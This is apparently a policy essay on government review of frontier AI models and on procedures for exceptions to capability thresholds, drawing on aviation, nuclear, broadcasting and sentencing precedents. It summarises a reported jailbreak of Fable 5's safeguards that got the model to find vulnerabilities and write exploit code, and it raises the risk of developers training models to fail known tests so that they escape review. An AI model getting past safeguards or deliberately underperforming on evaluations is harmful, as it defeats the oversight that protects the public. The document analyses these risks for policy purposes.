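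Amodei also wants companies that comply with the regulations to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports this liability and the freedom left to the states, but calls even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks many years of slower development are needed to make the risks very small. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If he is right, no domestic threshold can provide enough time, however well an agency sets it.

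### Waiting periods

The speed limit addresses the possibility that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement. According to WPXI, METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Amodei proposes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days for any model much more capable than its predecessors. During that time, the developer could not use the model to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period.

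If a company produced such a model every 120 days, a 60-day wait would keep each one out of capabilities research for half the time before the next arrived, and a 90-day wait for three quarters of it. The company could still use older models, so its research would slow by less than these fractions.

Safety work would be exempt, which makes sense because a capable model may help find faults in itself and other models. But it is hard to separate safety work from other work. For example, researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make models follow users' intentions, and it also made chatbots much more useful and profitable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the rule with the same exemption. As Tech Trenches points out, the company itself decides which projects count as safety work.

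*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published on the forum LessWrong earlier in November, makes a similar proposal but includes more of the procedures that an exception needs. Developers would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model's weights, and a hash is a short code that identifies exactly those weights without revealing them. The developer could use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later. The auditor would then know when the waiting period started, which nobody outside Anthropic can verify for its 14-day rule.

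The rule would apply once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Using that model as the baseline, rather than the most recent one, would prevent a developer from avoiding the wait through a series of small improvements. Suppose "substantially" means 10 points on some index and the last model to wait scored 100. A developer that then built models scoring 104, 108 and 112 would have to stop at the third, even though each scored only four points more than the one before. A developer that wrongly claimed to be below the threshold would face a penalty.

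The proposal allows one exception, for emergencies. If a harmful model was already causing damage and the developer had just trained one that could counter it, the auditor could permit early use of that checkpoint, only to respond to that incident. A second body would then have to confirm or revoke the permission, and the developer could use the checkpoint in the meantime. annawang leaves open how many days the second body should have. The emergency provision is a structured exception, meaning a departure that follows a set procedure, with stated grounds and a named decision-maker.

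## The United States review of frontier models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted two companies' newest models without having published a threshold, a procedure or a list of grounds. Officials were also designing a voluntary system for reviewing such models before release, and they have kept most of its rules private.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

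One part of the review was a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, designates models above a threshold as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials. The other part was a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get it early.

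In the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though press reports usually describe them as coming before public release. A developer that gave its partners another month would therefore release its model to the public after about 60 days. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the government's review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

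Crossing the threshold creates no legal duty. The order's section on frontier models expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance. But that limit applies only to that section, and another clause preserves any powers agencies have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not rely on it to challenge a designation.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not qualify a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that a voluntary scheme may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

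Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, told PBS that giving the NSA director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent", because the government could use it against companies it was in dispute with. One such company was Anthropic, which was suing to overturn the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The label bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology.

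### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, the company received an export-control directive covering both, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries or to foreign citizens. Mondaq (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply and that the government had never used these controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

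Accounts differ on who was affected because the directive barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. The directive included foreign nationals living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then tested less capable models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 (from the Chinese company Moonshot) could all find the vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including its own small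 model Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.

If those tests are right, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, so that harmful ones would be less likely to get through, and it concluded that the bypass had let through only requests within that margin. But nearly all the public detail comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's response to problems with the release had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

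The government also had reason to worry that the next bypass might go further, since officials had learned within days of the launch that outsiders could get past the classifiers on a model with exceptional cyber abilities. That seems a good reason for an urgent investigation and perhaps a short pause, but it is a poor reason for a restriction based on nationality, because an American criminal could have used the same prompts. The government seems to have chosen this form of restriction more because it had the legal power to impose it than because it suited the danger.

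Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research.

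The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1. By Anthropic's dates, the controls lasted 18 days and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19, although news reports say the restrictions lasted two weeks or roughly three. Anthropic introduced the earlier Mythos Preview in April, and Mondaq mistakenly gives that month as the release date of Mythos 5.

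Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote afterwards that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, the executive order had disclaimed any power of approval. Commerce had instead used an older law that the order left intact.

Customers also lost access without warning. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the directive, according to Mondaq, while Anthropic chose to negotiate.

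A capability threshold would not have settled this case, because nobody had discovered a new capability. The dispute was about how serious a failure of safeguards must be before the government withdraws a model, and Anthropic points out that no agreed standard exists. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it has begun drafting one that scores a bypass on four criteria:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
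- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack
- how easily others can find or obtain it

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. Someone would still have to decide what total justifies a suspension.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to stagger the release, according to Quartz (2026). On June 26, OpenAI opened a limited preview to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said it shared names and the government gave feedback. Chief executive Sam Altman told employees that approval was "customer by customer".

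There was no directive this time, but the request came less than two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's main product off the market. OpenAI might reasonably have expected the same if it refused. Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best way to reach a wide release as soon as possible, according to The Information. OpenAI called the step temporary and did not want government control of access to become normal.

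*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source as saying the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. That cut-off is relative, and nobody has published how similar to Mythos a model has to be to meet it. But OpenAI found that Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, had not reached the company's own Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one.

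CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported the approval on July 8, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's means | Export-control directive | Request |
| When it intervened | Three days after release | Before release |
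| Reported reason | A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards | Cyber capability similar to Mythos |
| Access during the restriction | None at first; selected US organisations could use Mythos 5 from June 26 | About 20 approved companies at first |
| Delay for the public | 19 days without Fable 5 | 13 days from preview to release |
| Published criteria | None | None |

*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the government cleared Mythos 5 for roughly 100 companies and federal agencies on the same day that about 20 companies got GPT-5.6. The difference may have been justified, since Anthropic had already been giving selected partners access to Mythos models for defensive work and officials may have known more about them. But without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treated similar cases alike.

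### The framework completed in August

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 the White House went through it with staff from those companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House decided not to publish the framework, so most public information about its contents comes from anonymous sources.

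By their account in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a model is covered if it is closed (its developer has not published the weights), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national-security risk. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. "State of the art" suggests another relative cut-off, which a model would stop meeting once others overtook it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, and reviewers would come from several agencies instead of one office.

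During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the developer's own employees would have limited access. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) notes that earlier proposals often neglected companies' internal use of unreleased models. If the limit is strict, a developer could lose the use of its best model for up to 30 days, which would resemble the waiting period that Amodei later proposed. Amodei would exempt safety work, but it is unclear whether the framework does.

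More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House had not done so.

### The exemption for open models

The framework exempts open models. *White House readies AI framework to review security risks* (McCabe, Isaac and colleagues, 2026) and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) both confirm this from their own sources. Neither article describes the exemption as limited to models made by US companies. The exemption covers all open models, so a developer qualifies by releasing its model openly and does not have to show anything about the model's risk.

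Open models have so far trailed the best closed ones. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cyber capability at six to seven months. New abilities will usually appear first in closed models, so if the government mainly wants early warning of them, it will learn less from reviewing the models that follow.

A voluntary American scheme also has little influence over Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy argues in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never suited to open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. If the government reviewed only American open models, it could delay them while users downloaded Chinese ones of similar ability. McCabe and colleagues add that the exemption could help companies trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

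The lag of open models behind the state of the art is a weaker reason to exempt them than it appears. An open model that lags would not meet the capability condition, so it would fall outside the framework even without the exemption. The exemption therefore matters only for an open model that has caught up, and the lag is no longer a reason to skip the review of that model.

If officials instead read "state of the art" as a fixed level, the exemption would matter sooner. A cyber capability that first appeared in a closed model in April would reach open models around October or November if the gap stayed the same. Attackers might then be getting the capability without safeguards for the first time, even though reviewers would already know it well.

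According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. This exemption is sensible because nobody can recall published weights, but it also removes the review from the releases where mistakes are hardest to correct. The EU, by contrast, relieves open models of documentation duties only if they do not pose systemic risk.

Some developers of open models do not welcome the exemption either. Nolan reports that they worry customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Companies working with open weights were also unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

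The exemption for open models may not last. Officials told companies on August 4 that they were considering extending the framework to these models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). The extension would cover models from American developers who choose to take part, but not the Chinese models that worry officials most.

### Secret tests and secret rules

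The government could keep secret the test tasks, the score that makes a model covered, and the procedure that follows. The case for secrecy is strongest for the tasks. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. The answers to a published test can also leak into training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, and a developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to fail the known tasks.

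A clearer drawback of keeping the score secret is that a company planning a months-long training run cannot tell whether the resulting model will be covered. The order partly addresses this by letting developers ask the government about a model under development. This works best for companies that already talk to officials regularly. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview.

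Secrecy also makes a decision hard to contest. A developer told that its model is covered could not check whether the testers had used a suitable harness, or whether a competitor with a similar score had been treated the same way. Hickok notes that even the model's developers may not learn the result if they lack security clearance. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress.

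Officials also told CAISI to pause public reports of its model reviews while the government implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

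Mitchell reports two defences of this policy: national security and the fact that the document is still changing. Reviewers may well need to keep some security arrangements private, such as where they store a model. The second defence is weak, since AI companies regularly revise their safety policies and publish each version with a date.

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework, arguing that an agency's final decisions are public records. Hickok had written in June that such requests could not obtain the benchmark's criteria or results. Both may be right, because Hammond is asking for the unclassified document.

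Critics who want different laws all object to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears overregulation, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models in public view.

### A public line with classified tests behind it

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes separating the decision to review a model from the tests used in the review. The government would publish a screening threshold based on compute or capability, so that developers knew when a review applied. Officials would then run classified tests, which they could change as attacks evolved. De Mooy takes the idea from export controls, where the government has long published limits on features such as encryption key length and processor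 speed while keeping its assessment methods secret.

The public line could, for example, cover any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or that completed a published simulated attack in at least 1 of 10 attempts. A developer could estimate the compute before training and measure the success rate itself. A developer above the compute line could not avoid review by training the model to fail the public simulation, and the classified tests would still measure the model's capabilities. If the line covered a harmless model, the developer would lose at most the time allowed for review. Heim and Koessler's initial filter works the same way.

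The comparison with encryption makes AI thresholds look somewhat better than they are. An engineer can read the length of a key from the design, and for a given method a longer key is harder to break by trying every possibility. Compute is much less closely related to cyber capability. De Mooy acknowledges this, calling compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". She would also test for dangerous capabilities, check for later training, and consider how widely and in what form a company releases the model, including whether it publishes the weights. These additions would catch more dangerous models, but each one that requires judgement makes it harder for a developer to know in advance whether its model will be reviewed.

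De Mooy's proposal would have helped most with GPT-5.6. OpenAI could have planned for a review before it finished the model, and customers could have seen that a published rule applied. She points out that nobody had defined when the 30 days began, what would justify an extension or what would happen when they ran out. She would require written reasons, a right of appeal and a fixed time limit, after which release would be the default.

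A public threshold for selecting models would have helped less with Fable 5, because it would not have told Anthropic which failures could lead to a suspension. Anthropic had spent weeks testing the model's safeguards with the US government before launch, but the directive still came, in response to a report that arrived after release. To make the grounds for suspension clear, the government would also need to publish how serious a bypass must be before it acts, perhaps using a severity scale like the one Anthropic and its partners are drafting.

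## How other regulated fields handle departures

De Mooy wants officials who review frontier models to give written reasons and allow appeals. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and federal judges have established procedures for departing from a general rule.

| Procedure | Who may start it | Grounds | Who decides | Record |
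|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft: special condition | The FAA, usually after a manufacturer applies for certification | A novel or unusual feature that existing rules do not cover adequately | The FAA | Published regulation for that design |
| Aircraft: equivalent safety | The manufacturer | Other features make up for not meeting a provision | The FAA | Memorandum |
| Nuclear: exemption | Any interested person, or the NRC itself | No undue risk, plus special circumstances | The NRC | Published decision |
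| Broadcasting: waiver | The station applying for a licence or a change to one | Special facts that make an exception serve the public interest | The FCC, subject to review in court | Written decision |
| Sentencing: departure (mostly abolished in November 2025) | Prosecution, defence or judge | A circumstance that the guidelines did not adequately consider | The judge, subject to appeal | Reasons in court and in writing |

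### Writing a rule for one aircraft

The FAA certifies each new type of aircraft against detailed regulations written for familiar technology. If those regulations do not adequately cover a novel feature of a design, the FAA adds special conditions, which are regulations that apply to that particular design (Code of Federal Regulations, *What is a special condition?*). Special conditions must establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing regulations (*Special conditions*, 14 CFR 21.16).

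The FAA's *Special Conditions* proposed extra requirements for a small Cessna jet that another company had fitted with new winglets and a system to reduce the load on the wings. The FAA's *Airworthiness standards*, written for a light jet called the Javelin, extends its conditions to any model that the manufacturer later adds to the Javelin's certificate, if that model has the same novel feature.

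Special conditions are routine. A US Government Publishing Office index (GPO, 2016) lists 29 Federal Register entries for them in the first eight months of 2016, for large aircraft alone.

Under 14 CFR 21.21, if a manufacturer cannot or does not want to meet an existing provision, the FAA may still certify the design if other factors compensate and make the aircraft just as safe. This is called a finding of equivalent safety. Suppose a regulation requires two separate warning lights, and a manufacturer installs a single screen with its own backup power. The FAA could accept the screen if pilots would notice a fault at least as reliably.

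### The Boeing 787's batteries

In 2007 the FAA issued special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787, because its regulations dealt with older battery types that are less likely to overheat and burn. One condition required the design to prevent any self-sustaining, uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure.

On January 7, 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston's airport. Nine days later, an All Nippon Airways crew made an emergency landing in Japan after another 787 battery overheated. Nobody died in either incident, but the FAA grounded the 787s flown by US airlines, and regulators elsewhere grounded theirs. All 50 of the aircraft in service stopped flying for more than three months.

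The special condition had prohibited this kind of failure, but Boeing and the FAA had wrongly concluded that the battery met it. Boeing had tested a battery by driving a nail into one cell to cause a short circuit. The cell gave off smoke but did not start a fire, and Boeing concluded that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the others. In 2014 the National Transportation Safety Board found that it had spread in the Boston battery. The board blamed Boeing for not designing for the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for failing to notice this flaw.

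Boeing had also estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. The whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours when the second battery failed. At Boeing's estimated rate, the chance of two or more failures in that many flight hours was at most about 1 in 20,000, so the estimate was almost certainly wrong.

Tests for an ordinary regulation have usually been used on many aircraft over many years, so engineers have had a chance to find faults in the tests. A special condition may need a new test for a new technology, and engineers then learn from the first aircraft in service whether the test was good enough. In April 2013 the FAA approved a redesign of the Boeing 787's battery, with more insulation between the cells and a steel enclosure to contain a fire. Investigators had not yet established what caused the short circuits in the original battery,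 so Boeing designed the new one to fail safely whatever the cause.

### Special conditions for AI models

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing system for frontier AI based mainly on FAA certification. A new agency would have to approve any model above 10^26 operations before training and again before release. The paper cites American commercial aviation's record of only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than 10 million flights a year. In January 2025, a collision near Washington killed 67 people.

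During training, the agency and the developer would draw up a "certification basis", a list of everything the model must satisfy before release. It would start with general requirements for all models, and the agency would add special conditions for unusual ones. The certification basis for the Airbus A380, the world's largest passenger aircraft, had 32 special conditions.

The agency could add conditions while the model was still training. If tests of a partly trained model suggested that the finished version would be able to browse the internet by itself, the agency could require that version to reliably obey robots.txt files, which list the pages that website owners want automated visitors to avoid. The developer would have to design a new test of whether the model obeyed them.

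The proposal also allows an upward departure for models below the compute threshold. The agency could bring such a model into the process if it had a new architecture, handled a new kind of input or seemed likely to have unusual capabilities. As with the EU's power to designate models, the agency would first have to learn that the model existed.

*Certified Safe* calls for specific, testable requirements and a list complete enough to show that the model is ready for release. Those aims can conflict. Compliance with robots.txt is easy to measure, but a model that always complied could still help a user attack a website. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that very specific requirements can create an illusion of safety and, like *From Principles to Rules*, suggests relying more on broad principles at first.

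Boeing and the FAA had about four years between the 787's special conditions and its first passenger flight, and they still relied on an inadequate test. A frontier model takes months to train, so a developer would have much less time to design a test and find flaws in it. The FAA also had an established level of safety to match, whereas nobody has established one for AI models.

### Exemptions for nuclear plants

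The NRC's procedure is stricter about who deserves an exception. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific exemptions* provision, 10 CFR 50.12, an exemption must be lawful, consistent with national defence and security, and free of "undue risk" to public health and safety. The NRC will not consider granting one unless at least one of these special circumstances is also present:

- The regulation conflicts with another NRC requirement.
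- Applying it would not serve its purpose, or is not necessary to achieve it.
- Compliance would cause undue hardship, or cost far more than the NRC expected or than similar plants pay.
- The exemption would bring a safety benefit that makes up for any loss of safety.
- The relief is temporary, and the applicant has tried in good faith to comply.
- The NRC did not consider some other important circumstance when it adopted the regulation, and an exemption would be in the public interest.

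High costs can therefore justify considering an exemption, but not accepting an undue risk. The last circumstance is broad enough to cover almost anything unforeseen, so if an applicant relies on it alone, the NRC's senior staff official must consult the commissioners before the agency grants the exemption.

The provision sets no numerical limit for "undue risk". The NRC can judge whether a risk is undue partly because it has decades of operating records and detailed studies of how reactors fail.

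The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) granted so many exemptions from its fire protection rules that the rules no longer gave a reliable picture of how plants protected themselves. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to electrical cables with a candle. The NRC responded in 1980 with detailed rules on matters such as the distance between cables. Many older plants could not easily meet them, and the NRC granted hundreds of exemptions. Inspectors then had to know each plant's exemptions as well as the rules. In 2004, the NRC gave operators the option of a different standard based on each plant's actual fire risk.

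A separate part of the provision covers exemptions for work that a company wants to begin before it has a construction permit. The NRC weighs the environmental harm, whether that harm could be repaired, whether the work would rule out alternatives, and the effects of delay. Granting the exemption does not commit the NRC to issuing the permit, so a company cannot use money it has already spent as an argument for approval.

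The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept its main test for exemptions in its new framework for licensing reactors, Part 53. The framework's *Specific exemptions* provision, in the Code of Federal Regulations, still requires that an exemption pose no undue risk and that special circumstances be present.

### Why an agency must consider a waiver

WAIT, a Chicago radio station, had to stop broadcasting at sunset each day. AM signals travel much farther at night, when the upper atmosphere reflects them. The FCC therefore reserved some frequencies after dark for stations that could reach distant rural areas. WAIT shared its frequency with a protected service from Texas. It asked the FCC to waive the rule and proposed an antenna that would direct its signal away from areas without local stations.

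The FCC returned the application as unacceptable because WAIT's plan would break the rules and WAIT had not challenged the rules themselves. Writing for a federal appeals court in *Wait Radio v. Federal Communications Commission*, Leventhal (1969) rejected this reasoning. Anyone who asks for a waiver accepts that the rule is generally valid and that their plan would otherwise break it, so neither point can be a reason to refuse.

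Leventhal linked an agency's freedom to govern by general rules to the existence of a "safety valve" for special cases. A rule that usually serves the public can fail to do so in a particular case, so the agency has to give a specific, well-supported request for an exception a "hard look" and explain its answer. He thought limited waivers would help an agency enforce a rule more strictly, because a rule that ignores hardship is more likely to lose support.

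The decision does not entitle applicants to a waiver. They face "a high hurdle even at the starting gate". They must describe particular facts and should support them with documents, and the agency may quickly dismiss general complaints. The agency also may not grant waivers on a whim. It needs a relevant standard, which it should state at least in published decisions and preferably in a rule.

Judge Danaher dissented because he thought the FCC had already examined the case closely enough. WAIT's own application showed that the station would interfere with reception across about 70,700 square miles, where almost 2.2 million people lived. Chicago already had more than 25 AM and 16 FM stations.

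The FCC reconsidered and refused again, this time giving reasons. Leventhal (1972) upheld the refusal in *Wait Radio v. Federal Communications Commission*. The FCC wanted to keep the frequency free for better future uses, such as a station in Maine that could serve people with no local service at night. It also objected to even minor interference because many small exceptions would add up. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar objection to judging AI releases by marginal risk.

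WAIT had offered to give up its night-time service if the FCC later needed the frequency. The court accepted that this would not fully solve the problem, because a station that has built an audience will fight to keep it. The case Bork reviewed in *City of New York Municipal Broadcasting System v. Federal Communications Commission* supports this concern. WNYC, a station owned by New York City, had a special exemption dating from 1943 that let it broadcast at night. The dispute over the exemption reached the FCC in 1954, and in the 1980s the city was still contesting the decision to end it.

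Courts also protect agencies from having to repeat the same debate. Under *Industrial Broadcasting Company v. Federal Communications Commission*, an applicant must show that its arguments differ substantially from those the agency considered when it made the rule. FCC regulations quoted by the D.C. Circuit (2017) still distinguish an application that merely breaks the rules from one that comes with a proper waiver request.

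### The end of most sentencing departures

Federal judges in the United States use guidelines to calculate a range of prison terms from the offence and the offender's criminal record. For example, an offence at level 20 gives a range of 33 to 41 months for someone with little or no record. Until 2005, a judge could depart from the range only if there was a circumstance "of a kind, or to a degree" that the Sentencing Commission had not adequately considered.

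The commission listed many grounds for departure. In the guidelines for organisations, which set fines, a threat to national security could justify an upward departure. A labour union convicted of embezzling its members' pension funds could receive a downward one, because a large fine might hurt the same members again. The lists were not exhaustive, so a judge could also rely on a ground the commission had not foreseen.

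In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that mandatory federal sentencing guidelines were unconstitutional because judges were increasing sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The guideline range became a starting point, and judges could impose a sentence outside it, called a variance, after considering broad factors set by Congress, such as the nature of the crime and the offender's history.

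Departures remained in the manual as a separate step between calculating the range and considering those factors. But a variance could rest on any fact that supported a departure, and on many others. The Supreme Court also held in *Irizarry v. United States* (2008) that judges did not have to give the parties advance notice of a variance, although they did for some departures. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) reports that departures declined steadily over two decades while judges relied more on variances.

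The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) removed most departures from its manual on November 1, 2025. It said it wanted to simplify the guidelines, reduce tension with the statute and match what judges already did. Judges now calculate the range and then consider the factors Congress set. The commission kept a provision for defendants who help the authorities and moved another, on early plea programmes, to a different chapter. It planned to preserve the deleted grounds for departure in an appendix, and it expected the change to be "outcome neutral" because judges can still rely on the same facts.

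The abolition is weak evidence against exceptions in general, because departures had become redundant. Since 2005, judges have had more freedom to sentence outside the range, so they could reach the same result with fewer formalities. This freedom seems to have made sentences less consistent. Crystal Yang, a legal scholar and economist, found in 2014 that differences between judges had doubled since the guidelines became advisory. Judges must still explain a sentence outside the range, and either side can appeal.

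The U.S. Sentencing Commission also uses records of past cases to simplify its rules. According to its *Simplification* (2026), it checked how often judges applied each of 298 provisions that adjust sentences for features of a crime, and deleted 26 that they seldom used.

### Which lessons transfer to AI

The duty to give reasons transfers most easily to AI because it does not depend on a long record of accidents. In WAIT Radio v. FCC, Judge Leventhal could tell from reading the FCC's first answer that it was inadequate, without deciding whether WAIT should broadcast at night. A court could likewise check whether an AI regulator had considered a developer's evidence, even if the judges could not assess the model themselves.

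Tests of equivalent safety and undue risk are harder to apply to AI, which lacks the long operating records of aviation and nuclear power. A regulator could compare a new model with one it had already approved, but the approved model might have caused no visible harm simply because it had been available for only a few months. Using each approved model as the baseline for the next would also let small increases in risk add up.

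Mistakes are also easier to reverse in some of these fields. Regulators grounded every 787 within days, and an appeals court can order a new sentence, although it cannot give back time already served. How easily a mistake with an AI model can be reversed depends largely on whether the developer has published the weights. The NRC's questions about early construction work are useful here because they concern whether the harm could be undone. A regulator can often answer that even when it cannot estimate how likely the harm is.

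These procedures would be too slow for AI. The FCC studied its night-time frequencies for 16 years before revising the rules in 1961, and WAIT's case took more than four years from the first refusal to the final judgment. By then a frontier model would be obsolete, so a developer that won its case would gain almost nothing. A regulator that needed years to correct a mistaken approval would act long after most of the harm was done.

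Federal judges sentence more than 60,000 people a year, so the Sentencing Commission can use statistics to learn which provisions matter. An AI regulator might decide a few dozen cases a year, perhaps only two or three of them involving biological weapons, so it would have to learn mainly from the reasoning in each decision and from what happened to the model afterwards. If those decisions were kept secret, outside researchers would have almost no cases to study.

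## Designing a procedure for departures

No AI law contains a full procedure for departures. The EU's comes closest, but it sets no deadline for answering a provider. Many of the missing parts appear in other sources, including research on safety cases, the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers, and *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends procedures to other agencies.

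The choices are easier to judge against a specific rule, such as a hypothetical law that puts a model in a restricted tier if its training took more than 10^26 operations or if it succeeds in at least 10% of attempts at a published simulated cyberattack. The developer may offer a restricted model only from its own servers, only to users whose identity it has checked, and only with classifiers that block dangerous requests. It may release any other model after notifying the regulator.

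The law itself should give officials the power to depart from these thresholds. The Administrative Conference of the United States wants agencies to make sure that Congress has authorised their exceptions, according to The Regulatory Review's *How Agencies Should Use Waivers and Exemptions* (2018). Officials who lack a suitable power may use an unsuitable one, as the US government did when it imposed export controls in response to a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards.

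### Who may start it

Only the developer should be able to apply for a downward departure, since nobody else has a reason to prepare the evidence. Because a developer will rarely ask for stricter treatment, the regulator, a scientific panel, an employee of the developer or an outside researcher should be able to refer any model below both lines for an upward departure.

Competitors could abuse the referral process by referring a rival's model just before its launch. A referral should therefore describe a specific ability or failure that reviewers can check, and it should not delay the release unless the regulator finds reasonable grounds for concern. The regulator could then hold the release for 14 days while it runs tests.

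Developers should also be able to apply before training ends. The regulator could give a provisional answer that states which test results would lead to approval, then decide once the finished model has been tested. The developer would learn early whether it needs to build the safeguards, and much of the review would overlap with training.

### Which facts count

| Fact | Supports leniency | Supports strictness |
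|---|---|---|
| Form of access | The developer hosts the model and can monitor it | Anyone can download the weights |
| Users | A few organisations with verified identities | Anonymous members of the public |
| Safeguards | Outside testers tried hard to defeat them and failed | Only the developer has tested them |
| Tools | The model can only return text | The model can run code, control equipment or start copies of itself |
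| Reversibility | The developer can withdraw the model within hours | Nobody can recall the model, or the harm would be permanent |
| Comparable models | An equally capable model is already available without safeguards | The model would be the first to offer the capability |
| Defensive benefit | Identified defenders can repair weaknesses before attackers get the model | Attackers and defenders would get it together |

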